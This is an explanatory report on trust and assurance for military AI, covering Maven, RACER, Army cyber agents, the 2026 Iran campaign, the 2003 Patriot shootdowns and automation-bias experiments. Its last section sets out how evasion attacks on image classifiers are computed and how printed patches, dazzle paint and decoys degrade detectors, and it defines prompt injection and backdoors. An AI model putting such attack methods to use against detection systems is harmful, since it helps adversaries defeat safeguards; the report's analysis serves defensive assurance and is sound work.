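# Trust and assurance for AI in safety- and security-critical military missions

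## Critical military missions and the AI now used in them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in imagery, steer vehicles, defend computer networks and advise commanders. Assurance is the engineering work of gathering evidence that such a system will do what its mission requires, even when an enemy tries to make it fail. Engineers have done this for aircraft and weapon software for decades. Today's AI is harder to assure because programmers don't specify its behaviour line by line. This difficulty matters most in two kinds of mission.

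A mission is safety-critical if a malfunction can kill or injure people or destroy property without any enemy action, and security-critical if a successful attack on the system gives an adversary a serious advantage. Collision avoidance for drones is mainly safety-critical because a software error can make aircraft crash even in peacetime. Network defence is mainly security-critical. A failed intrusion detector kills no one immediately, but it may let an intruder read war plans for months. Target recognition is both. Software that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher can kill the passengers without any enemy action, and an enemy who learns how to make a launcher look like a bus can protect the launcher from attack.

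To assess safety, engineers can estimate how often something goes wrong by chance. Those estimates do not predict what an opponent will do, so security analysis starts from a threat model, a stated assumption about what an attacker knows, can reach and can change. For target recognition, one threat model might assume an enemy who can repaint vehicles but has never had access to the software. Another might assume an enemy who slipped doctored images into the software's training data. The same system can resist the first enemy well but be very vulnerable to the second. To find such weaknesses, a military can use a red team, a group authorised to attack its own side's system.

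### Four kinds of military AI

In this report, a model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "truck". Training is the automatic process of adjusting those numbers, over many examples, until the outputs are close to what the model's designers want. An agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one.

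Perception models pick out objects in images, video and other sensor data. The best-known military examples feed the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system is used. Vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone feeds and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all in one interface. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps's targeting cell of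 about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

Much of the software that steers vehicles is conventional code, but newer control software relies on trained models to judge what lies ahead. RACER, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, produced a set of algorithms, data and neural networks (the type of model behind most current AI) that can drive any suitably equipped ground vehicle off-road without GPS or a prepared map. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports that Army engineers used a RACER vehicle in an October 2025 demonstration with a rocket-launched charge that clears lanes through minefields, and that a cavalry squadron sent smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance in an exercise the following month. On October 15, 2026, four RACER vehicles searched for targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky. *Army tests autonomous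 robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes how one vehicle climbed a hill and stopped when it detected a possible target, two others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike followed. A human operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone. This was an experiment, and the Army is still some way from fielding the technology.

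Maven uses language models, the technology behind chatbots, to search and summarise intelligence reports, answer questions in plain English and draft possible courses of action for staff officers. The language models also process the output of the perception models. A former chief technology officer of Maven's geospatial side told the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book CSIS cites, that a language model can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. A vision model's error can therefore reach a commander in a fluent paragraph, without the original image.

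The fourth kind is the agent that acts on networks. Army Cyber Command set up a unit called Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build such agents, and by October it had mapped out a complete Cyber Protection Team of them, with roles such as network analyst. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports the procedure as described by the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank. The agents train, then operate in a sandbox (an isolated copy of a network where mistakes do no harm), and over time the task force lets them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's live network. Humans check their work and retrain them before the next task. The command plans to loosen the limits step by step. Eubank said that none of the agents had yet strayed. This is encouraging, but it is a commander's own account of about six months, and it covers agents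 doing their normal work, not agents under attack by someone trying to turn them against the Army.

### What AI did in the Iran campaign

The largest test of these tools in war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States opened Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. Defense One (2026), using military fact sheets and statements, reported strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first day. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, gives a total of more than 13,000 by April 6.

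Both numbers count targets that American forces hit, but some later accounts turn the first into a count of targets that AI chose. The opening of a Washington Post report, reprinted in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), gives 1,000 as the number of targets struck. It describes Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude embedded in it, as helping to provide targeting and prioritisation. In a later passage, which the blogger Reece (2026) copied out, two people told the Post that Maven with Claude had "suggested hundreds of targets" during the planning, with coordinates and a ranking by importance. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, link to the Post's report but go further, writing that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" in the first 24 hours.

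Other testimony points to a smaller role. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign followed months and in some cases years of planning against this set of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. A source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that its main task was sifting intelligence reports and that humans still drove the targeting. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a longer list of uses from The Wall Street Journal, which includes target identification and battle simulation. The safest reading is that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in a day and that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets beforehand. No one outside the government knows how many of those suggested targets were among the 1,000.

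Claims about speed need similar care. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. That invasion also came before Maven, so the two comparisons probably use different measures.

One strike on the first day hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. According to the assessment, the building was also put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times, however, that the cause was probably human error and not new technology, and Klare considers AI's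 role unclear. In either account, outdated data in the targeting process led to deaths without any enemy interference, so target recognition is safety-critical even when no one attacks it.

### How widely the Pentagon uses AI

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. That number rose to about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a senior official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Every US combatant command uses Maven, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, supply and budgeting. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, at one point during the Iran campaign. It adds that a heavy individual user might use a quarter of a million tokens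 a day, so the peak equaled the daily use of about 80,000 such people.

The numbers for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform for general-purpose AI, are larger still, with almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Yet in June, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) put adoption at under half of the department's employees. A running total may include people who tried the platform only once, and routine work such as editing a memo is not a critical mission, so Maven is the better gauge. All of these figures measure volume, and outsiders cannot tell from them how often Maven marks the wrong object. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had produced in the Iran war.

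The suppliers have changed as quickly as the number of users. Until spring 2026, Claude was the only leading commercial language model in use on the Pentagon's classified networks. On May 1, 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some contracts were unfinished at the time and that the Pentagon gave no dates for deployment. Several of the eight companies are included mainly for their chips or data centres.

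Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by September and that Maven had moved months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael called reliance on a single model a mistake and said that Maven's users had since tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. According to a BBC report published in Prensa Libre in early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon was no longer using Anthropic's tools. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one falls behind or stops working with it. It also means that the language model inside a targeting platform changed within months, during a war, and testers could apply little of what they had learned about Claude's mistakes to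 its successors.

### How conventional software earns approval

Flight and weapon software takes longer to enter service. Engineers first write requirements that state in checkable terms what the software must do, such as commanding one aircraft to climb if two are on course to pass within a set distance of each other. In a hazard analysis, they then identify how the system could cause harm and add requirements that remove each hazard or limit the damage. Programmers write code so that others can trace every requirement to specific lines and to a test, and any lines without a requirement need an explanation. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires this tracing in both directions. After testing, a named official reviews the evidence and accepts the remaining risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, a larger risk needs a more senior official's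 signature.

Testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the usual target for critical computer-controlled systems at less than one failure in a billion demands (a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act). If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 3/p. For a rate of one in a billion, that means about three billion tests without a failure, or about 95 years at one test a second. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the rest of the assurance comes from a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them.

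Traceable code is the step with no direct equivalent for a trained model. A model runs on ordinary code, but that code mostly multiplies and adds, and it looks much the same whether the model recognises tanks or tumours. The relevant behaviour comes from the numbers that training produced. Nobody can identify which numbers carry out the requirement "do not label a school bus as a launcher", or show that the rest never interfere with them. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to developers arriving at a model's behaviour by experimenting on a limited set of examples, and they consider it infeasible at present to understand such systems as well as conventional assurance requires.

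The other steps still apply, but less fully. Engineers can write requirements for the whole system ("a human must confirm every target"), but no one can specify in pixels what a launcher looks like, so they train a model on examples instead. Those examples serve as the specification, which does not cover whatever they leave out. Hazard analysis still works on a model's surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Jatho and colleagues that applied it to a face recognition system in criminal justice and found previously unrecognised hazards. But the method cannot trace a fault through the model itself.

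Testing is less informative for a trained model than for conventional software. A programmer who can read the software's code knows that all altitudes between two thresholds take the same path through it, so one test can stand for thousands. There is no such guarantee for a trained model. It may give a wrong answer for an image that differs only slightly from one it got right, and attackers exploit this weakness.

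An official's approval of a model covers only one set of weights, which retraining replaces. Retraining can change behaviour anywhere in the model, so testers can't trace which requirements are affected and retest only those, as they can with conventional code. RACER's manager says that retraining, which used to take weeks, now takes a day. Kane and Chaudhry see the same problem in language models and think that testing them once and deploying them forever is obsolete. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy nonetheless calls for the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

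## Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

A commander who gets a new model within a month of its release has to decide how far to rely on it before anyone knows much about its mistakes. Three ideas that bear on this decision are often blurred in everyday speech. Trust is how far people do rely on a system, which can be measured from a log of their decisions. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that reliance, whether or not anyone has discovered it. Assurance is both the evidence-gathering described earlier and its result, justified confidence that the system has the properties its mission needs.

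Official definitions of assurance are close to this one. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, treats it as a compelling case for a system's trustworthiness and warns that such a case guarantees nothing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk, as long as it stays within a defined scope. That condition matters a great deal in war because an enemy often tries to push the system outside its scope. The paper calls a system "assured" once the relevant people have enough confidence in it and have accepted the case for it. But officials can accept a weak case, so a system may be called assured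 when it should not be relied on.

### How trust and merit come apart

People can trust an untrustworthy system. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system relied on software that misidentified two friendly aircraft as missiles (described in full below).

Operators can also ignore a system that is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

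A system can be good without anyone having demonstrated it. Suppose two mine-detecting models have each passed 300 tests without a miss. One misses a mine once in a million times and the other once in a thousand. The worse model had a 74% chance of passing every test (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), so the results barely help a commander to tell the two apart. Assurance produces evidence that distinguishes them, though it does not improve the better model. According to Dstl, without such evidence people may use a system too soon, while it is still unsafe, or too late, after missing the chance to benefit from it.

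### Testing the official vocabulary on one example

Estimates of how often a system fails at random help with safety but not with security, because the probability of a successful attack can jump from almost zero to near certainty once the enemy finds a method that works.

Separate offices often check safety and security, and both can miss the same weakness. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose safety board confirms that the mechanical parts meet their targets, while a penetration-testing team looks for familiar software vulnerabilities. Both approve the robot, although neither has checked whether a printed patch in front of the camera could make it swerve into someone.

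Reliability is the ability of a system to do its job. It differs from safety, since a missile that never launches is unreliable but fairly safe. Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when conditions change.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June 2026, requires national security agencies to use AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definitions are short:

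- Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even ones the designers did not intend.
- Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues chosen objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

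Suppose a recogniser labels 99% of ordinary images correctly but fails on every image an enemy has prepared. It is reliable if the given conditions are ordinary images and the requirement is 99% accuracy, but close to worthless if the conditions include an enemy. The definition of reliability leaves the choice of conditions to whoever writes the requirement.

The definition of robustness does not specify the level of performance or the circumstances. A tester could vary the fog, the light and the camera angle, record a score of 97%, and honestly call the recogniser robust without having tested it against an adversary who searches for the model's weak points.

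The recogniser is probably steerable too, because its developers wanted it to find launchers and trained it to do so. Its controllability is harder to judge. Operators can watch the screen and switch the recogniser off, but they can't correct an error they don't notice. For example, if the recogniser draws no yellow box around a disguised launcher, the street looks ordinary to the analyst.

The White House defines AI security separately, as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. This definition does not clearly cover an enemy who repaints a launcher so that an AI system misidentifies it, because the enemy has not stolen data, altered files or shut down a server. An official could interpret "integrity" broadly enough to include correct answers under attack, but the wording does not require that interpretation.

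Average accuracy also hides the problem. Suppose the recogniser examines 10,000 vehicles in a day, 20 of them launchers, and the enemy has disguised all 20. If it misses every launcher but labels 99% of the other 9,980 vehicles correctly, its overall accuracy is still 98.8%. The military needs a security property here, which is a statement of what the system will or will not do when someone attacks it. For example, "An enemy who can repaint launchers, but has never had access to the software, cannot make the recogniser miss more than one in twenty." Testers can try to disprove that statement, which is hard to do with a claim that the recogniser is "robust".

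### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's software was conventional code, not a trained model, but its operators, like Maven users, had to decide whether to believe the label on the screen. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at anything it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it.

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just Iraq's. The battery's electronic "friend or foe" query got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault,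 most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But Patriot crews were trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules. It listed the training and firing doctrine among eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing codes and the planning of air routes.

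After the Tornado, commanders tried to add a second check before firing by keeping the launchers on standby. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how this failed. He is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's study of the human errors involved. Radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen, and an officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor hit and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

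The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification equipment had performed very poorly, that air defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the war in Iraq. Designers had built Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones. Patriot engaged all nine real missiles, and the board judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriot therefore deserved a lot of trust for hitting missiles, but much less for distinguishing them from friendly aircraft in a crowded sky.

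Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the misclassification problem before the war, but engineers did not fully fix it and operator training did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had made people confident, and few wanted to hear bad news. This account partly vindicates Hawley, who had written a warning about automatic mode in 1992, but the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board agree on the central point that crews had been taught to trust the software.

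Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI lie in how people use it and over-rely on it, and calls it a myth that they lie in the technology itself. The Patriot case supports the point about over-reliance, but the technology was also at fault. Over-reliance was dangerous because the classification criteria were bad, and the RAF inquiry blamed both.

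After the second shootdown, trust in Patriot gave way to distrust, though the system's ability to stop a ballistic missile had not changed. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, as Hawley puts it. Luckily, no more missiles came.

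### What experiments show about human reliance

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its record justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, with some of those features hidden. Each person played five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, participants saw a teammate's verdict after giving their own and could switch answers. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing,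 and whether its verdict was correct.

Participants switched verdicts in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI teammate, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These rates are only indirect evidence of bias, because people should switch when the advice is correct. Stronger support comes from participants who had done badly during practice. The more AI background they had, the more accurately they used the AI's advice, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

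In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the algorithm was wrong and the participant could have seen that from the picture, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the earlier group. These estimates adjust for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task. They can't adjust for timing, because the earlier group took the survey in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues think military training helped but say they cannot prove it.

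Their figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions gave AI advice, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and to count keeping that answer as a rejection. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower than 44%.

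The most useful result for assurance is how cadets reacted to the description of their teammate. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. Whether the teammate was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it is if the description is true. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the teammate's verdict was right, and the cadets had no way to know that. Responding sensibly to claims about testing therefore keeps soldiers safe only if the claims are accurate.

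The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst overlooks a disguised launcher because no yellow box marks it. It also did not involve a language model. The cadets received only a verdict, whereas a Maven user may receive a fluent paragraph with coordinates and a ranking. Kane and Chaudhry expect such writing to make operators defer too much. This is plausible, but it was not tested in the study by Kahn and colleagues, which they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

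### Why a good record can mislead

Kane and Chaudhry also warn that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then bypass it in the field. Not knowing where a model fails can lead operators to defer to it too much or too little. Suppose a recogniser is right 99.8% of the time in daylight and 60% at dusk, dusk images are 2% of the total, and a human analyst working alone is right 90% of the time in any light. The recogniser's overall accuracy is 99%. An analyst who knows only this number will follow the recogniser at dusk, when it is much less accurate than a person. After seeing it fail on a few evenings, the same analyst may stop using it altogether and lose almost ten points of accuracy in daylight. An analyst who knew about the failures at dusk would use the recogniser by day, ignore it at dusk, and be right 99.6% of the time.

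Operators are more likely to over-rely on a system that has worked well for a long time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An enemy gains more from the same deception by waiting until operators have stopped checking the system.

Peacetime use also tests a model on different inputs from those it would meet in war. A million correct answers on everyday images can show that errors on such images are very rare, but not that no image defeats the model, and an enemy needs to find only one that works repeatedly. Even though nobody was trying to fool Patriot's software, its crews were misled by a record from an earlier war because the sky had since become more crowded.

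The enemy may also hold an attack back until a war. Suppose an officer thinks there is an even chance that a model has a weakness the enemy knows about. If the enemy would save the attack for a war, a year of peacetime use without problems is equally likely whether or not the weakness exists, so the chance is still even after that year. To learn anything about the weakness, the officer's own side has to look for it. Dstl asks assessors to look for weaknesses in every system, and warns that if they find no evidence against a system, they probably haven't looked hard enough.

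## Deceptive inputs and hidden backdoors

An enemy can attack a model through the inputs it receives in use, or through the data and files its developers used to build it. In an evasion attack, the enemy alters an input so that the model misreads it. In prompt injection, the enemy plants instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's instructions. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in the model in advance and later activates with a chosen trigger.

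### How an evasion attack finds a weak point

An image classifier scores each of its possible labels and outputs the one with the highest score. Each possible photo can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. The model divides this space into regions, one for each label. Training moves the borders until most of the example photos lie in the right regions. But the examples fill almost none of the space, and training does little to control where the borders run elsewhere. A photo of a missile launcher can therefore lie very close to the region for "bus", but in a direction that changes in weather or camera angle would not move it.

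The attacker wants the nearest point on the other side of a border. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state the problem in a form equivalent to this:

minimise ‖x − x′‖ₚ over all x′ in S, subject to argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) ≠ argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and fᵢ(x) is the model's score for label i. "Argmax" picks the label with the highest score. ‖x − x′‖ₚ is the size of the change, and p determines how it is measured. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel value. S is the set of images the attacker can produce. The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the model give a different label. An attacker who wants one particular mistake replaces the condition with a stricter one, such as "the top label for x′ is bus".

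Attackers usually solve this with a variant of gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. During training, software calculates how a tiny change to each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. An attacker leaves the weights alone, does the same calculation for each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. After enough steps, the model assigns the image to a different class.

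The change can be so small because its effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of a million pixel values, with every weight of size m, some positive and some negative. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by one unit mostly cancels out, typically shifting the score by about 1,000m (the square root of a million, times m). An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can choose the direction of each one-unit change so that they all move the score the same way, shifting it by 1,000,000m. The two images look equally grainy to a person, but the attacker's changes have a thousand times the effect. Neural networks are more complicated, but they behave much like weighted sums when the input changes only slightly. A recogniser that copes well with fog and sensor noise may therefore still fail against someone who is trying to fool it.

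The calculation requires a copy of the model. An enemy without one can design the change on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) takes this approach. It designs a vehicle pattern using only one detector, YOLOv3, and tests the pattern on others as well.

### Patches and paint in tests

In war, an enemy can rarely edit the pixels of a camera feed and has to change the objects in front of the camera instead. The set S in the formula shrinks to whatever people can print, paint or build, and the change has to work from many angles and in different light. But it no longer has to be small, because a garish pattern works as well as an invisible one if no person examines the image closely.

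The best-known military example is in Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) and is based on the recollection of a DARPA official, Phil Root. Engineers spent six days training a robot's person detector on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day they challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected, and all eight did. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up dressed as a fir tree. The detector had learned to recognise people walking, and these Marines did not look like that. This is an anecdote about one early detector, and the Marines knew exactly where the robot was. But it shows that people can find a model's blind spots by guesswork, without mathematics or access to its code.

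DARPA also funded research on more deliberate deception. DARPA's *GARD* describes a programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, that aimed to replace defences against single attacks with defences against broad categories of them. Its researchers released a platform for comparing defences (Armory), a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a set of images for studying how printed patches affect object detectors (APRICOT). In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said that an enemy who knows the algorithm can design a sticker that makes it overlook an object or mistake a tank for a school bus. Turek called GARD's defences state of the art, and DARPA gave some of them to the Pentagon's AI office as the programme wound down in fiscal 2024.

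*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) examines how well such stickers work on real vehicles. Woo and Lee trained YOLOv3 to detect cars from above and used full knowledge of the model to design two kinds of patch: a poster of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the roof, and a set of strips, 3.2 metres long, for the ground around the car.

They first pasted the patches into images on a computer. The optimised roof patch cut the detector's average precision, a standard score that reflects both missed cars and false alarms, from 56% to 6%. A random pattern on the roof cut it to 20%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to their optimised pattern, but the random one caused a drop about 70% as large. Their other measure, the detector's confidence that a car was present, supports their claim better, since it fell by 73% with the optimised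 roof patch and by 29% with the random one.

Woo and Lee then printed the patches and filmed three cars. At a street site, from about 40 metres up, the roof patch lowered the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its usual level. In a car park, where a drone filmed from about 60 metres in direct sunlight, confidence stayed at 51% of normal in one set-up and 75% in another. If a detector is normally 90% confident and reports anything above 50%, a fall to 34% of normal hides the car (0.34 × 90% ≈ 31%), but a fall to 75% does not (about 68%). The ground strips had lowered confidence the most in simulation, by 86%, yet in the street it stayed at 43% of normal in one set-up and 75% in the other. Attackers who rely on simulation can therefore choose the wrong patch, and defenders can misjudge the risk.

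Several other recent results come from even easier test conditions. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success in its physical test, but the target was an 18-centimetre 3D-printed car in front of projected scenes, and there were too few test images for a reliable precision score. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* used 1:24 scale model cars. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds its patterns from a fixed palette, as ordinary camouflage does, and explicitly does not claim physical stealth.

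An attacker also has to consider the people who look at the images. *VFACamou* (2026), which presents clothing designed to hide soldiers from drones, notes that people easily spot most patterns of this kind. Its own patterns are meant to deceive both the software and human observers, which is harder than deceiving the software alone. The paper reports much lower detection rates on several detectors with patterns that still blend into the surroundings. An analyst can provide some protection against a crude patch, but only by also checking images in which the software found nothing.

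### Stripes, dummies and decoys in Ukraine

Russian forces have tried cruder methods in the field. In 2026 they began painting white patterns over the dark green of Ural and KAMAZ trucks, including the wheels and tyres. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* describes two versions, one with zebra stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* compares the paintwork to the "dazzle" patterns of First World War ships. The painted trucks appeared as Ukraine stepped up AI-assisted drone strikes on Russian supply vehicles.

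Todd Humphreys, who works on navigation and sensing at the University of Texas, thinks the paint can work. In the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Humphreys explains that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", so they no longer resemble the images the software was trained on. Unlike Woo and Lee's patches, the stripes do not need to target a particular model. But Humphreys expects each design to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the software on thousands of images of painted trucks. The stripes might then even help a drone tell a Russian truck from a civilian one.

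The paint does little against other sensors unless it also hides heat. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an expert comment from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms and on how the drone combines ordinary cameras with thermal ones. It also depends on who is flying the drone. Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) points out that people still fly battlefield drones remotely and can see a zebra-striped truck very well. The stripes suggest that Russian units hope the paint works, but they are weak evidence that it does without a count of how often drones miss painted trucks compared with plain ones.

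Other deceptions add false targets instead of hiding real ones. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports mannequins in Russian trenches. In the air, Russia has mixed its armed drones with unarmed foam or wooden ones since 2024. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) explains that these decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a device that gives a small object a large radar echo, so that they look like armed Shahed drones. Maurin cites media estimates that decoys have made up half of the drones in these attacks. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500 each, which makes shooting at decoys affordable again.

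A decoy of this kind exploits the radar more than the model. If a decoy and an armed drone return exactly the same echo, the model cannot tell them apart, and retraining it on that radar's data cannot help. If the echoes differ a little, a model trained on confirmed decoys can learn the difference, as Maurin accepts. At the front near Pokrovsk in January 2025, Maurin made a fake radio call that drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker within two minutes, but this deceived people, not an automated classifier. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys and has a commercial interest in their success, but openly describes their effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result.

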